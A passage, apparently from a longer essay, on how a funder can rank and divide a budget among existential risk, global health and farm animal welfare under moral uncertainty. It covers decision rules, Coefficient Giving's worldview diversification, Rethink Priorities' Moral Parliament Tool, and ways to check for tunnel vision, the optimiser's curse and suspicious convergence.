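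Lloyd tries to stop the regress at the first step. If people must treat moral uncertainty just like factual uncertainty, every dispute about risk also applies to moral risk, including whether to be cautious about it. If the two kinds of uncertainty differ, people could be certain of one rule for moral uncertainty despite their doubts about risk. Baker mentions the related possibility that people should follow the correct decision theory even if they don't know which one it is. Both replies are consistent, but neither helps an undecided funder work out which rule to be certain of.

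### Reporting the result

Since no rule has won general agreement, the analyst should give the funder the original table and the verdicts under several rules, then identify which choice changes the verdict. The last column below shows how high the credence in the future-inclusive view must be for existential risk to come first, if the credences in the other two views stay in the same ratio.

| Rule | Existential risk | Health | Farm animals | Credence needed |
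|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible theory | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 39% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, raw scores | 301.4 | 7.75 | 4.0 | 0.5% |
| Best and worst rescaled to 1 and 0 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 32% |
| Equal variance | 0.07 | 0.21 | −0.28 | 34% |
| Borda count | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 22% |
| Proportional split | 30% | 45% | 25% | No single winner |

At the funder's 30% credence in the future-inclusive view, the result depends mainly on whether that view's larger stakes should count. If they should, and the raw scores are even roughly comparable, existential risk ranks well ahead of health. If the stakes are instead treated as equal across views, health has a narrow lead that would disappear if the funder's credence rose by five percentage points.

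The analyst has 50% credence in a theory of this kind. If the rest is divided in the funder's proportions, every rule in the table that produces a winner ranks existential risk first. She and the funder would therefore learn more from discussing why her credence is 50% and the funder's is 30% than from arguing about the Borda count.

The facts can matter even more. If the danger never ends and the risk stays at 20% a century, the 1,000 falls to 0.5. Health then comes first under every rule in the table that produces a winner, even at the analyst's 50%, and existential risk gets nothing under the proportional split. She could tell the funder that existential risk comes first if the danger is likely to end soon and the funder lets the larger stakes count, but that health comes first under whichever rule the funder prefers if the danger will continue at its present level.

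## Dividing a budget among worldviews

The invented funder has one grant to give to a single programme, but a foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year can support several and must decide how much each gets. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) practises worldview diversification, which means dividing its money among several worldviews instead of giving it all to the one that looks best.

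### Four worldviews

The current policy, in Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, rests on four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing favours evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people.
- Global Catastrophic Risk aims to prevent unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
- Scientific and Technological Progress looks for improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another.
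- The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to other animals.

These four worldviews don't correspond to four moral theories. Someone certain of the total view could hold any of the first three, depending on what she believes about evidence and how change happens. Someone who cares only about people alive now could also hold the second, if she accepts Shulman and Thornley's figures. An analyst with 50% credence in a moral theory therefore can't simply assign 50% of a budget to the worldview it seems to match.

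Coefficient Giving presents the case against its own policy first. An investor who knew which stock would do best would buy only that stock, and a foundation has even less reason to hedge, because doing no good with a grant is not like going bankrupt. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, the article on which the current statement draws, shows how far apart two causes can be. Malaria nets then saved a year of life for about $100. Campaigns against cages spared more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better, a dollar bought

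200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years,

at one cent each. If a hen-year matters as much as a human year, the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human year matters 100 times as much, they still did 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter, they did none. The two causes come out level only if a hen-year is worth about a ten-thousandth of a human year, and Karnofsky thinks the true ratio is unlikely to fall in so narrow a range. A funder who supports both is therefore probably giving a lot of money to the worse one.

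Coefficient Giving diversifies across worldviews because it thinks that some cannot be compared on a common scale, that returns diminish within each, and that working in several fields has practical benefits. One benefit is option value, since a funder that already has staff and contacts in a field can expand there quickly if its views change. Its staff also learn from one another, because work on global health informs work on biosecurity and people who reason from different starting points notice one another's blind spots.

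The practical benefits justify keeping a team in each field, but not necessarily giving each field much money. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give useful feedback. He expected the benefit of adding more staff to usually fall off quickly. A funder that staffed each field this way could keep its options open with a small part of its budget.

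### What changed after 2016

Karnofsky's 2016 article had no settled list of worldviews, and it argued for diversifying mainly on the basis of expected value. He tended to think that the plausible worldviews were "in the same ballpark of expected value", so diminishing returns would favour splitting the budget among them. He raised the possibility that the worldviews shared no common scale mostly as a doubt about that argument. Coefficient Giving now considers the lack of a common scale the most compelling reason to diversify, and rejects even the value of saving a life today as a common unit. It concedes that its position is controversial.

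The organisation has also changed how it describes its method. In 2016 it funded each cause until returns fell steeply or clearly dropped below what the money could do elsewhere, using cash transfers to poor people as a rough benchmark. It now says it generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard. Neither approach uses a precise formula.

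However, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a method closer to the old one. The organisation has historically tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", so that an extra dollar would do roughly the same amount of good in any of its funds. That requires a common measure of good, which the worldview statement rejects. The two accounts are compatible if the organisation compares returns only where it trusts the comparison, as between two health charities, and uses credibility for the rest. But the accounts don't show where it switches from one method to the other.

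### Where the money went

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports more than $400 million in grants for people and farm animals. That portfolio includes health, farm animals, scientific research and housing reform, so it covers three of the four worldviews. If both totals use the same accounting, roughly $600 million went to reducing catastrophic risks. Technical AI safety research received $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024.

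*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* roughly estimates that 50% of the money across the wider network of organisations that promote effective giving goes to global health, 30% to catastrophic risks and 10% to animals.

The balance may look very different in 2026. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, about as much as it gave in total in 2025 (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It describes the increase as a one-off surge.

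Coefficient Giving says it chose GiveWell mainly because GiveWell had a higher funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness a funder will accept. This reason has little to do with moral pluralism. Coefficient Giving was lowering its own bar for health grants to one year of healthy life per $100, or about 4.5 in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell's bar was 6. Moving a dollar from Coefficient Giving's weakest health grants to GiveWell's weakest grants would therefore do about a third more good. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, also sees modest diversification value in GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants. Otis Reid, who leads its health and wellbeing work, thinks the comparison of bars already accounts for that value.

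### How far diminishing returns spread a budget

Diminishing returns give even someone certain of one moral theory a reason to spread money. Karnofsky guessed that in a field such as farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. He imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the other nine. Let X be the good that a tenth of the budget would do in one of the nine.

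- Everything to the best worldview: 2 × 5X = 10X.
- A tenth to each: 5X + 9X = 14X.

An even split does more good than concentrating the money, but a funder can do even more by moving money until an extra dollar does the same amount of good everywhere. If the same curve holds at every level of spending, the best worldview should get 53% and the others about 5% each, for a total of 15.7X. The same calculation applies to ten health charities evaluated under a single moral theory.

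The spread shrinks quickly as the leader's advantage grows. The table gives the leader's ideal share of the budget on Karnofsky's curve and on a gentler one where four times the money does twice as much good.

| Leader's advantage over each of the other nine | Share if 10× the money does 2× the good | Share if 4× the money does 2× the good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 5 times | 53% | 74% |
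| 20 times | 89% | 98% |
| 100 times | 98.8% | 99.9% |

Karnofsky accepts that his argument for dividing a budget among worldviews fails if one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better than the rest. The argument is also weak where returns barely fall as spending grows, as he thought was true of cash transfers.

Suppose the invented funder can now divide its grant. With the raw scores, expected choiceworthiness was 301.4 for existential risk, 7.75 for health and 4.0 for farm animals. If those figures describe what equal sums would achieve, then even on Karnofsky's steep curve existential risk should get about 99.3% of the money, health 0.5% and farm animals 0.2%. A 30/45/25 split to match the credences would need some other justification.

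### Sharing without a common scale

Incommensurability could be a reason to divide the budget even if returns never fell. In that case, a funder who can compare human lives with hen-years should give everything to whichever programme does more good per dollar, but a funder who can't make that comparison has no way to calculate which to fund.

But the lack of a common measure for lives and hen-years doesn't show that dividing the money is better than spending it all on hens. To justify a split, the funder needs a further principle, such as that every credible worldview should have some influence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like a proportional split, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it. Lloyd's imaginary agents, who each own a share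 of the budget, are meant to provide that support.

Karnofsky offered a different principle in 2016, which the current statement leaves out. He imagined people with incompatible values making an agreement before they know who will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money than the others should fund everyone's most important causes until returns diminish.

Suppose ten such people each have a 10% chance of getting the whole fortune. On Karnofsky's curve, a tenth of the money does one unit of good for a cause and all of it does two. Without the agreement, each person expects 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units for her own cause. If the winner shares equally, each is sure of one unit, five times as much. With constant returns, the whole fortune would do ten units of good, so each person would expect one unit with or without the agreement, and only the risk-averse would have a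 reason to sign. The argument therefore works without a common scale, but much of its strength depends on diminishing returns.

### Fixed shares and missed trades

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that a funder who gives each worldview a fixed amount every year can leave every one with less than it could have had.

Suppose a health team and an animal team each have $10 million a year for two years. In the first year, an extra $1 million would save 300 lives or spare one million hens. In the second year, the best health projects are already funded and new animal projects have appeared, so an extra $1 million would save 100 lives or spare three million hens. The animal team could lend the health team $1 million in the first year and get it back in the second.

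| | First year | Second year | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health team | +300 lives | −100 lives | +200 lives |
| Animal team | −1 million hens | +3 million hens | +2 million hens |

Both teams gain, and each still spends $20 million over the two years. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The funder can recognize it as an improvement without knowing how many hens are worth one human life.

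Sempere traces the loss to inconsistent relative values. In the first year, moving money from hens to people means helping about 3,300 fewer hens for each extra person saved, and in the second year it means helping 30,000 fewer. He infers that a funder who keeps the same shares in both years is using two different exchange rates. He would prefer to estimate the value of progress in each cause relative to the others, then equalise marginal returns across causes and years. He admits that this isn't possible yet, because estimates are fairly advanced in global health but very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. He thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions.

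The best reply is that the case calls for a loan, not an exchange rate. The health team judged the deal by lives and the animal team by hens. If the teams trade until no further deal helps both, the money will be divided as though a single exchange rate applied in both years, but that rate will result from the trades and the starting shares. Sempere objects that negotiated rates are "dangling", because they depend on things like how stubborn each side is. That dependence matters less when one funder owns the whole budget and can set fair terms. But the starting shares still affect the result, so the funder has to justify them, and Coefficient Giving's appeal to credibility only begins to do that.

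Sempere thinks that more elaborate schemes, such as trade between worldviews, can probably fix the flaw, but he regards them as hacks and suspects a deeper problem with the approach. He quotes a 2017 post in which Open Philanthropy planned separate pools of capital, each with its own standards for whether to spend or save, and takes this as a sign that the foundation's relative values were inconsistent too. Such pools would still remove part of the loss in the invented case. The animal team could save $1 million for the second year on its own, though the health team would still need a lender. The post also proposed an "outlier opportunities" principle, under which one worldview gives up a modest amount of ordinary good so that another can do an unusually large amount. Sempere finds this inelegant, but it would allow some of the larger trades without an exchange rate.

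Rethink Priorities describes several other bargains between worldviews. In a compromise, two worldviews that would each have spent $100 on their own favourite project pool the $200 for one they both like. Unless returns increase with scale, each has to rate the shared project at least half as good as its favourite. People who care mainly about the far future, people alive now, or animals will rarely all rate the same project that highly. Worldviews that would cancel out each other's efforts can agree to stop. Worldviews can also bet with each other. For example, one that expects rapid progress in AI could take extra money now and promise to give up more later if the progress doesn't come.

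Loans and bets are risky because circumstances may change before repayment. In the invented case, the animal team gives up helping one million hens now to help three million later, so the loan is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is above one in three. A loan also needs one side willing to wait. Coefficient Giving is accelerating its health spending in 2026, partly because it expects more donors later and partly because advanced AI might make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid. Its AI team also sees urgent opportunities, so neither side may have much reason to lend.

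### The Moral Parliament Tool

A funder that has settled on worldviews and credences can use software to see how different rules would divide its budget. Rethink Priorities built the Moral Parliament Tool for this purpose, and it works in four steps.

First, the user chooses worldviews. Each has an attitude to risk and a weight from 0 to 1 for each thing it might value, including humans and other kinds of animal, present and future individuals, creating good and preventing harm, and pleasure, flourishing and justice. The built-in Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, and is highly averse to risk.

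Second, the user chooses from 19 hypothetical projects. Each has a scale, which is the value it would probably create if it succeeded and someone gave full value to all its effects. Each also has probabilities of failing, backfiring or succeeding unusually well, and a breakdown of who benefits and how.

Third, the tool scores every project on every worldview. Clatterbuck (2025), in *Navigating donation dilemmas*, describes the core of the calculation: multiply the share of the project's effects that go to each thing by how much the worldview values that thing, and by the size of the effects. Take an invented project with a scale of 100 that gives 90% of its benefits to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. If a worldview values humans at 1 and the animals at 0.2, the project gets

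100 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 92

before the tool considers the other categories and the risks. A worldview that values both groups at 1 would give it 100.

In the last step, the user assigns delegates to each worldview in proportion to her credence in it and picks a rule for dividing the money. The options include most of the rules already applied to the funder's table and others such as approval voting, in which a delegate accepts any division at least 80% as good as her ideal one.

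By default, the value of spending on a project grows with the square root of the money spent. A delegate who thinks one project is twice as good as another will therefore want to split the money 80/20 between them. This means a budget can be spread across projects even when the rule is to follow the most credible theory. Users can turn off the square-root setting to see how much of the spread comes from disagreement between worldviews.

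### A parliament of effective altruists

In one published run, Rethink Priorities set up the parliament to represent the effective altruism community. In a 2019 survey of that community, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with duty-based ethics. A quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which holds that only reducing suffering matters. The researchers gave utilitarians two thirds of the delegates and made a quarter of those delegates negative utilitarians. They divided the other third among views that depart further from standard utilitarianism. The run covered nine projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

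| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Most credible theory | Strongly favours catastrophic risk |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Everything to shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A spread across causes, with little for standard health projects |
| Each worldview spends its own share | The widest spread |
| Nash bargaining | Almost the same as the row above |

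The last two rows nearly match because, in the tool, worldviews that fail to agree each spend their own share. Bargaining changes the result only if a deal benefits every worldview, and such deals are rare in the tool. The researchers found the same general pattern when they removed diminishing returns, so the square-root setting doesn't explain the differences between rules.

Only part of the input came from the survey. Respondents named the broad view they identified with most, but the survey didn't measure how unsure each of them was. The researchers had to decide how many delegates each specific theory should get, and they gave egalitarianism a large number to represent people who focus on animals. They also set the projects' probabilities and benefits, which they often found hard to agree on. They chose the default scales partly because they gave each worldview a ranking that seemed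 intuitive, so a plausible ranking from the tool is weak evidence that the scales are right.

The scale assigned to a project can change whether it is favoured. The Cassandra Fund is a hypothetical project that warns the public about existential threats to win safety laws. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project, but it did poorly in a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview. When the researchers multiplied its scale by about ten, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining both favoured it, but approval voting still did not.

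In *AMA* (Fischer, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2024), a question-and-answer session with the tool's makers, Clatterbuck said that for her the choice of rule depends on what kind of community people want to be. This criterion suits a movement whose members disagree, and perhaps a foundation with several departments. It is less useful to a single analyst with divided beliefs, who has no other members to treat fairly.

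She can still test her own numbers in the tool, which since 2025 has let users enter new worldviews and projects through a spreadsheet. She should vary the existential risk programme's scale by much more than a factor of ten, because assuming that the danger never ends was enough to cut its score 2,000-fold.

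## Checking for tunnel vision

Changing the numbers in a table tests only the options and theories already in it. After six years on existential risk, the analyst may have left out a programme that would rank above hers, or scored it from a vague memory, and no rule for combining the rows would reveal the mistake.

Working on one cause is not itself a mistake. Suppose two people each spend the year comparing ways to detect a new pandemic early. One weighed several causes three years ago, wrote down why she chose this one, and can say what would change her mind, such as good evidence that the danger will never end. The other has never looked at another cause. Their work looks the same until something changes elsewhere. If a new method makes it ten times cheaper to spare a hen from a cage, the first asks whether her ranking still holds, while the second either doesn't hear about it or doesn't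 see its relevance.

Specialists who stay in one field can compare similar interventions, build on published trials and learn enough to catch each other's errors. But an expert who spends years studying whether bed nets or malaria vaccines save lives at lower cost may never ask whether the money would do more good if spent on farm animals. She measures benefits in years of healthy human life, which makes her comparison precise but excludes animals.

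### Alternatives nobody has examined

Suppose the programmes in two causes are equally good, with scores in each spread evenly between 0 and 100. An analyst who knows thirty programmes in her own cause and only two in the other should expect the best she knows in each to score about 97 and 67 respectively. She will think her own cause has better programmes, even if every score she has is accurate.

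In 2025 Rethink Priorities estimated how much staff time ten organisations, most of them close to effective altruism, spent on different kinds of comparison. It measured staff time in full-time equivalents, each equal to the working time of one full-time employee.

| Kind of work | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking programmes within one cause | 198 | 89% |
| Ranking causes | 20 | 9% |
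| Ranking programmes across causes | 4 | 2% |

The researchers worked mainly from public staff lists, checked some figures briefly with the organisations, and then estimated how each team divided its time. They were generous in some of what they counted. The 59 people they counted within causes at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, include about 45 who mostly make grants. They also counted 32 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI and 15 at another AI policy institute, though much of the work such people do doesn't involve ranking anything. Without those three groups, the share of work within causes falls from 89% to 82%.

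80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, was hard to classify. Rethink Priorities estimated that about three of its five relevant staff compared causes, one compared programmes across causes and one worked within a cause. But 80,000 Hours had just announced that it would concentrate on AI, so Rethink Priorities counted all five in the first row. Using the original estimate would lower that row's share only to 88%. The second row depends much more on a single employer, the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which accounted for nearly 16 of the 20. Its researchers mostly studied general questions in philosophy and economics and seldom compared causes by name.

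Rethink Priorities has a stake in this question, because its own staff did more than three of the four full-time equivalents of work across causes and it recommends that the movement do more. Its count may still be accurate, but it can't show what the right balance would be. Comparing causes may need fewer people, since there are far fewer causes than programmes and one good comparison can guide hundreds of specialists. A commenter added that GiveWell's founders looked at education and other familiar charitable causes before they settled on global poverty, so some specialised work rests on an earlier comparison. Rethink Priorities replied that many researchers now work for funds that can spend money on only one cause, whatever the researchers find.

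Ranking causes isn't always enough either, because the best programme may not be in the cause with the highest average. Suppose three programmes in one cause score 40, 50 and 60, while four in another score 1 each and a fifth scores 200. The first cause has the higher average, 50 against about 41, but the best programme is in the second. The analyst should therefore ask a specialist in farm animal welfare for the three best programmes he knows, and compare them with her own best three. If she can't think of anyone to ask, that may itself be a sign of tunnel vision.

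### Who gives the answers

Asking other people helps only if they could have answered differently. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Of the 59, 43 wanted the existential risk community to spend more on addressing the danger that a group of people uses AI to seize lasting power, which the survey called AI-enabled human takeover.

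The 25% is not an estimate of extinction risk. One respondent put that risk below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely. Some respondents doubted that disempowerment would be a catastrophe if human values survived.

One critic called the exercise an echo chamber. The organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas and had given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, some of which argued for more work on human takeover. They then polled the guests and reported what "leaders and key thinkers" believed. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another commenter named five schools of thought that the invitations might have missed, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of these five were decently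 represented.

An organiser accepted that an event on existential risk attracts people who share certain views, and that the agenda and some popular memos stressed human takeover. But attendees' votes soon decided which memos appeared first, and the organiser thought many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Neither side had the data to settle this, but the organisers could check by comparing early answers with late ones.

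Selection can produce a high average estimate even if people don't influence each other. If a hundred people's estimates of some risk are spread evenly from 0 to 40%, their average is 20%. If only those above 20% work on it professionally, the average inside the profession is 30%. At the summit, no published estimate was below 5%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting exercise, estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after dropping the highest and lowest 5%. The summit's question was broader, since it covered every cause and included disempowerment, but that difference is hardly enough to explain why none of its published estimates were very low.

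The survey also asked only how people who work on existential risk should divide their own resources, so it did not compare their work with other causes, such as providing bed nets. The analyst can use the results, with some caution, to choose between projects in her field, but not to decide whether the field should come first. For that she needs the views of people who did not choose to work on existential risk, such as epidemiologists or civil defence planners, and above all one or two who studied the argument for it carefully and went to work on something else.

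### When a whole field changes its mind

Opinion within a field also shifts, and an analyst may change her mind along with it without realizing that she has learned nothing new. Hutchinson noticed her own views shifting as longtermists around her moved their focus from extinction towards other dangers, such as extreme concentration of power. She listed the developments that might justify the shift and, separately, the social causes that could have produced it whether or not it was right.

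The first list contains three developments. Making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend looks more feasible than some people expected, which lowers the risk that an AI system kills everyone. AI has advanced gradually enough for ambitious people to see what is coming and make plans, but too fast for governments to adapt. And in her view, the American federal government has become more hostile to safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

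The social causes were harder to admit. Upheavals such as the turnover of OpenAI's board had made the ambitions of powerful people vivid. American politics had become more tribal, so defending democracy felt urgent. Longtermists had also gained many allies who care little about the very distant future and find a power grab more believable than extinction. This gave longtermists an incentive, perhaps unconscious, to talk about power grabs.

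A vivid event is often only weak evidence. Suppose Hutchinson had thought a boardroom struggle was 60% likely if the danger from power-seeking is high and 50% likely if it is low. If she started with 50% credence that the danger is high, the struggle should raise her credence only to about 55%, however alarming it was to watch.

She also applied the method to her old view that survival lasts and little else does. She had tended to round the chance of locking in a set of values down to zero and the chance that survival would be permanent up to one. She thinks intuitions about what lasts may be of little use after a transition to superintelligent machines. She ended up giving the other dangers somewhat more weight, though she worried that she was still deferring to the prevailing opinion around her.

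MacAskill's low estimate of the risk of permanent extinction already favoured the new priorities, but he also argued that some correction was due, whatever prompted it, because spending on AI safety was perhaps ten to a hundred times spending on AI-enabled concentration of power. He reported that 16 people at the February summit had ranked nine problems, placing concentration of power first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth, though he warned that the sample was tiny and probably skewed. Nobody disputed that opinion had moved, and the poll could not answer Hutchinson's question of whether it had moved for good reasons.

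Tobias Häberli agreed that a shift had taken place in the previous two years, but he thought the movement had been unusually preoccupied with extinction just before that, and that people talked more about good futures a decade ago. If he is right, the shift is partly a return to that earlier interest.

The analyst can copy the two lists. For each important view she has changed in the last few years, she should cross out the social causes and ask how confident the remaining reasons would make her. Then she should do the same for her earlier views, including the one that brought her into the field six years ago.

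### Why the leading candidate looks too good

Suppose ten programmes are each worth 100, and a researcher's estimate of each is equally likely to be 50 or 150. Her estimates are right on average, but she funds the programme with the highest estimate. That estimate is 150 unless all ten are 50, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, so she almost always funds a programme worth 50 less than she estimated. This is called the optimiser's curse. Choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to select an overestimate, and the problem gets worse with more options or larger errors.

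The curse can also lead analysts to rank the wrong option first. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) imagines two threats whose true chances of wiping out humanity are 0.25% and 1%. A researcher estimates the first at 2%, eight times its true value, and the second at 1.1%, which is nearly right, so she concentrates on the smaller threat.

titotal went on to simulate a researcher who ranks 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of 1 in 10 million, so that threats at least ten times as dangerous are a tenth as common. The researcher's errors are huge, with about a third of her estimates wrong by more than a factor of 100. Over thousands of runs, she typically overestimated her top threat by a factor of 50,000 to 60,000. With ten threats instead of 100, the factor was about 1,000. With somewhat smaller errors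 and more variation between threats, it was a little over 100.

These figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check, because human extinction has never happened. The power law, which titotal names as the most likely flaw in the argument, comes from phenomena such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks, where it describes how large and small events of one kind compare. One commenter objected that the choice of inputs explains the result, because the true threats in the main example differ by a factor of only about 100 while the errors span eight orders of magnitude.

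The inputs also settle much of the dispute in advance. Under this power law, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%. An estimate of 10% is therefore almost certainly a mistake before anyone looks at the arguments for it. Nobody can overestimate a threat 50,000-fold unless its true probability is below 1 in 50,000, because no probability can exceed 1. People who worry about engineered pandemics or AI deny that the true probability is that low.

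Another commenter, Jack_S, pointed out that people came to fear AI through particular arguments, often before anyone ranked threats numerically, and that the simulated researcher never learns from evidence. titotal replied that early overestimates can spread through a close-knit community, so someone who has studied only one threat may inherit an error from whoever ranked that threat highest. Debate may not correct the error. In the forecasting tournament, few participants changed their minds, even though they had financial incentives to persuade one another.

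The curse matters most when some estimates are much less reliable than others. MaxReith noted in the discussion that if all the estimates are equally unreliable, the option with the highest estimate is overrated but still the best bet. titotal's second simulation mixed 50 well-understood threats with 50 speculative ones, whose estimates were typically wrong by ten times as much. The leading speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the leading well-understood one, but was actually about a quarter as dangerous.

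A researcher can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average for similar options. If the true values have a standard deviation of s and the errors in an estimate have one of e, and both are normally distributed, she should keep a fraction

s² / (s² + e²)

of the gap between the estimate and the average. Take programmes that average 100, with s equal to 30. A well-tested programme has an estimate of 130 and an e of 10, so she keeps nine tenths of its lead and revises it to 127. A speculative one has an estimate of 160 and an e of 60. She keeps only a fifth of its lead, which leaves it at 112, behind the first. GiveWell has made a rougher adjustment of this sort, cutting its estimate for deworming by a factor of about eight because so much depended on one trial. titotal looked for similar corrections to estimates of existential risk and found none.

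For existential risk, the analyst doesn't know the average or either standard deviation, but she can still work out how large an error would change the ranking. The 1,000 in the funder's table would have to fall to about 21 before health wins on the raw scores, which means it would have to be about 47 times too high. An error that large would be absurd in a trial of bed nets, but it is quite possible when a guess about the chance of averting a catastrophe is multiplied by a guess about the size of the future.

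### Values inside the definitions

A narrow moral outlook can affect an estimate before anyone assigns a number, by shaping the definition of what to estimate. Cremer and Kemp (2021) make this complaint about existential risk studies in *Democratising Risk*, which they wrote as researchers at two of the field's main centres. They argue that the most influential work rests on a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts: the total view, strong longtermism and transhumanism, which sees value in moving beyond present human biology.

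Their clearest example is Bostrom's classification of existential risks, which includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the most advanced technology possible. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new inventions would fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. That would baffle many people. An analyst who adopts the definition also accepts this judgement, perhaps without noticing.

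Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share this outlook. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, and only some of those would accept the total view. They concede that an unusual view may be correct, but they worry that a small group, based largely in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and dependent on a few very rich donors, advises governments on risks that everyone bears. They want a more diverse field and more public deliberation over which risks are worth taking.

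They also propose that researchers separate four subjects:

- Extinction ethics asks how good or bad human extinction would be on different moral theories.
- Existential ethics asks which forms of society, now and in the far future, are better than others.
- The study of catastrophic risks asks what could cause a global catastrophe, and how likely it is.
- The study of extinction risks asks what makes human extinction more or less likely.

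To estimate the chance of "existential catastrophe", an analyst first has to decide which futures are worth having, and so what would count as losing humanity's potential. She can estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone without making that judgment. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it also covers permanent dystopia and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

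Ord proposes making humanity safe first and leaving the question of what to aim for to a later "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp object that people can't tell which events threaten humanity's potential until they have some idea of what that potential is. They concede that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter and that an asteroid strike would rule out good futures of nearly every kind. But people disagree about cases such as permanent stagnation, or mass surveillance to prevent terrorism.

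They consider two other replies. The first is that scholars are merely exploring ideas, to which they answer that the field has already influenced a report by the UN Secretary-General and advice to the British government. The second is that the field also works on moral uncertainty. They welcome this work, but point out that the usual methods tend to favour the total view once future populations are large, as Greaves and Ord found.

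A defender could add that the practical case often doesn't need the techno-utopian premises. Shulman and Thornley argued for pandemic defences with the same methods that governments use for road safety, so people don't need a peculiar moral outlook to support such work. Their argument doesn't change the definitions, though. In public deliberation, a citizens' panel might depend heavily on its briefing papers, since Schubert and colleagues changed many people's answers about extinction with just a short paragraph about the future. Cremer and Kemp also recognise that the four subjects can't be kept completely separate. For example, an analyst can't decide whether to work against a permanent dictatorship without some view about which societies are worth preventing.

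She can at least label each risk on her list with the moral theories that count it as a disaster. An engineered pandemic that kills billions is a disaster on nearly every theory in her table, while a permanent halt in technology is a disaster only on some. If her favourite projects mostly address the second sort of risk, much of her case for them depends on one theory in the table.

### Agreement that comes too easily

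The analyst may find that existential risk comes first on her own theory and on most of the others. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Lewis, 2016) explains why she should be wary of this result. In its example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she cares mainly about human welfare, he replies that giving to the opera is best for that too.

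If scores on two standards are unrelated, the best of 100 options on one has a 1 in 100 chance of being best on the other. Usually the scores are loosely related. For example, what is good for the arts tends to be somewhat good for welfare. But different options still tend to come first on each standard. People who run fast can generally throw far, yet the best sprinters are not the best throwers, partly because elite athletes train for one event at the expense of the other and partly because each event also depends on abilities that matter less in the other. It is less surprising for one option to be best on both standards when the list is short, the standards are closely related, or a few options are far better than the rest. With only three programmes, as in the funder's table, the same one would come first under two unrelated theories a third of the time.

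Suppose an honest search would favour the opera on both standards 20% of the time and a biased one 90% of the time. If Eleanor initially thought there was a 50% chance that Oliver was biased, she should raise that to about 82% after hearing his claim. He may be right even if he is biased, so she still has to look at his arguments.

Lewis suggests watching for new beliefs that don't change what you do. For example, someone who works on global poverty becomes convinced that the far future matters most, then concludes that poverty charities are the best way to improve it. She says that direct work on the future is too speculative, but doesn't ask whether the effects of bed nets on the next million years are any less speculative. She also keeps recommending the same poverty programmes without asking which would help the future most. Lewis admits that he has argued this way himself.

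He found no good examples among people who worked on far-future causes, and admitted that his own bias might explain this. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* supplied one. The founder of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, set it up partly to persuade people to fund research on safe AI, and much of the reasoning there ends up recommending that. The reader didn't necessarily disagree with the conclusion. A person may also keep defending one cause for innocent reasons. The head of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, said that audiences often expected her to argue that poverty was the top cause, when she was deeply unsure.

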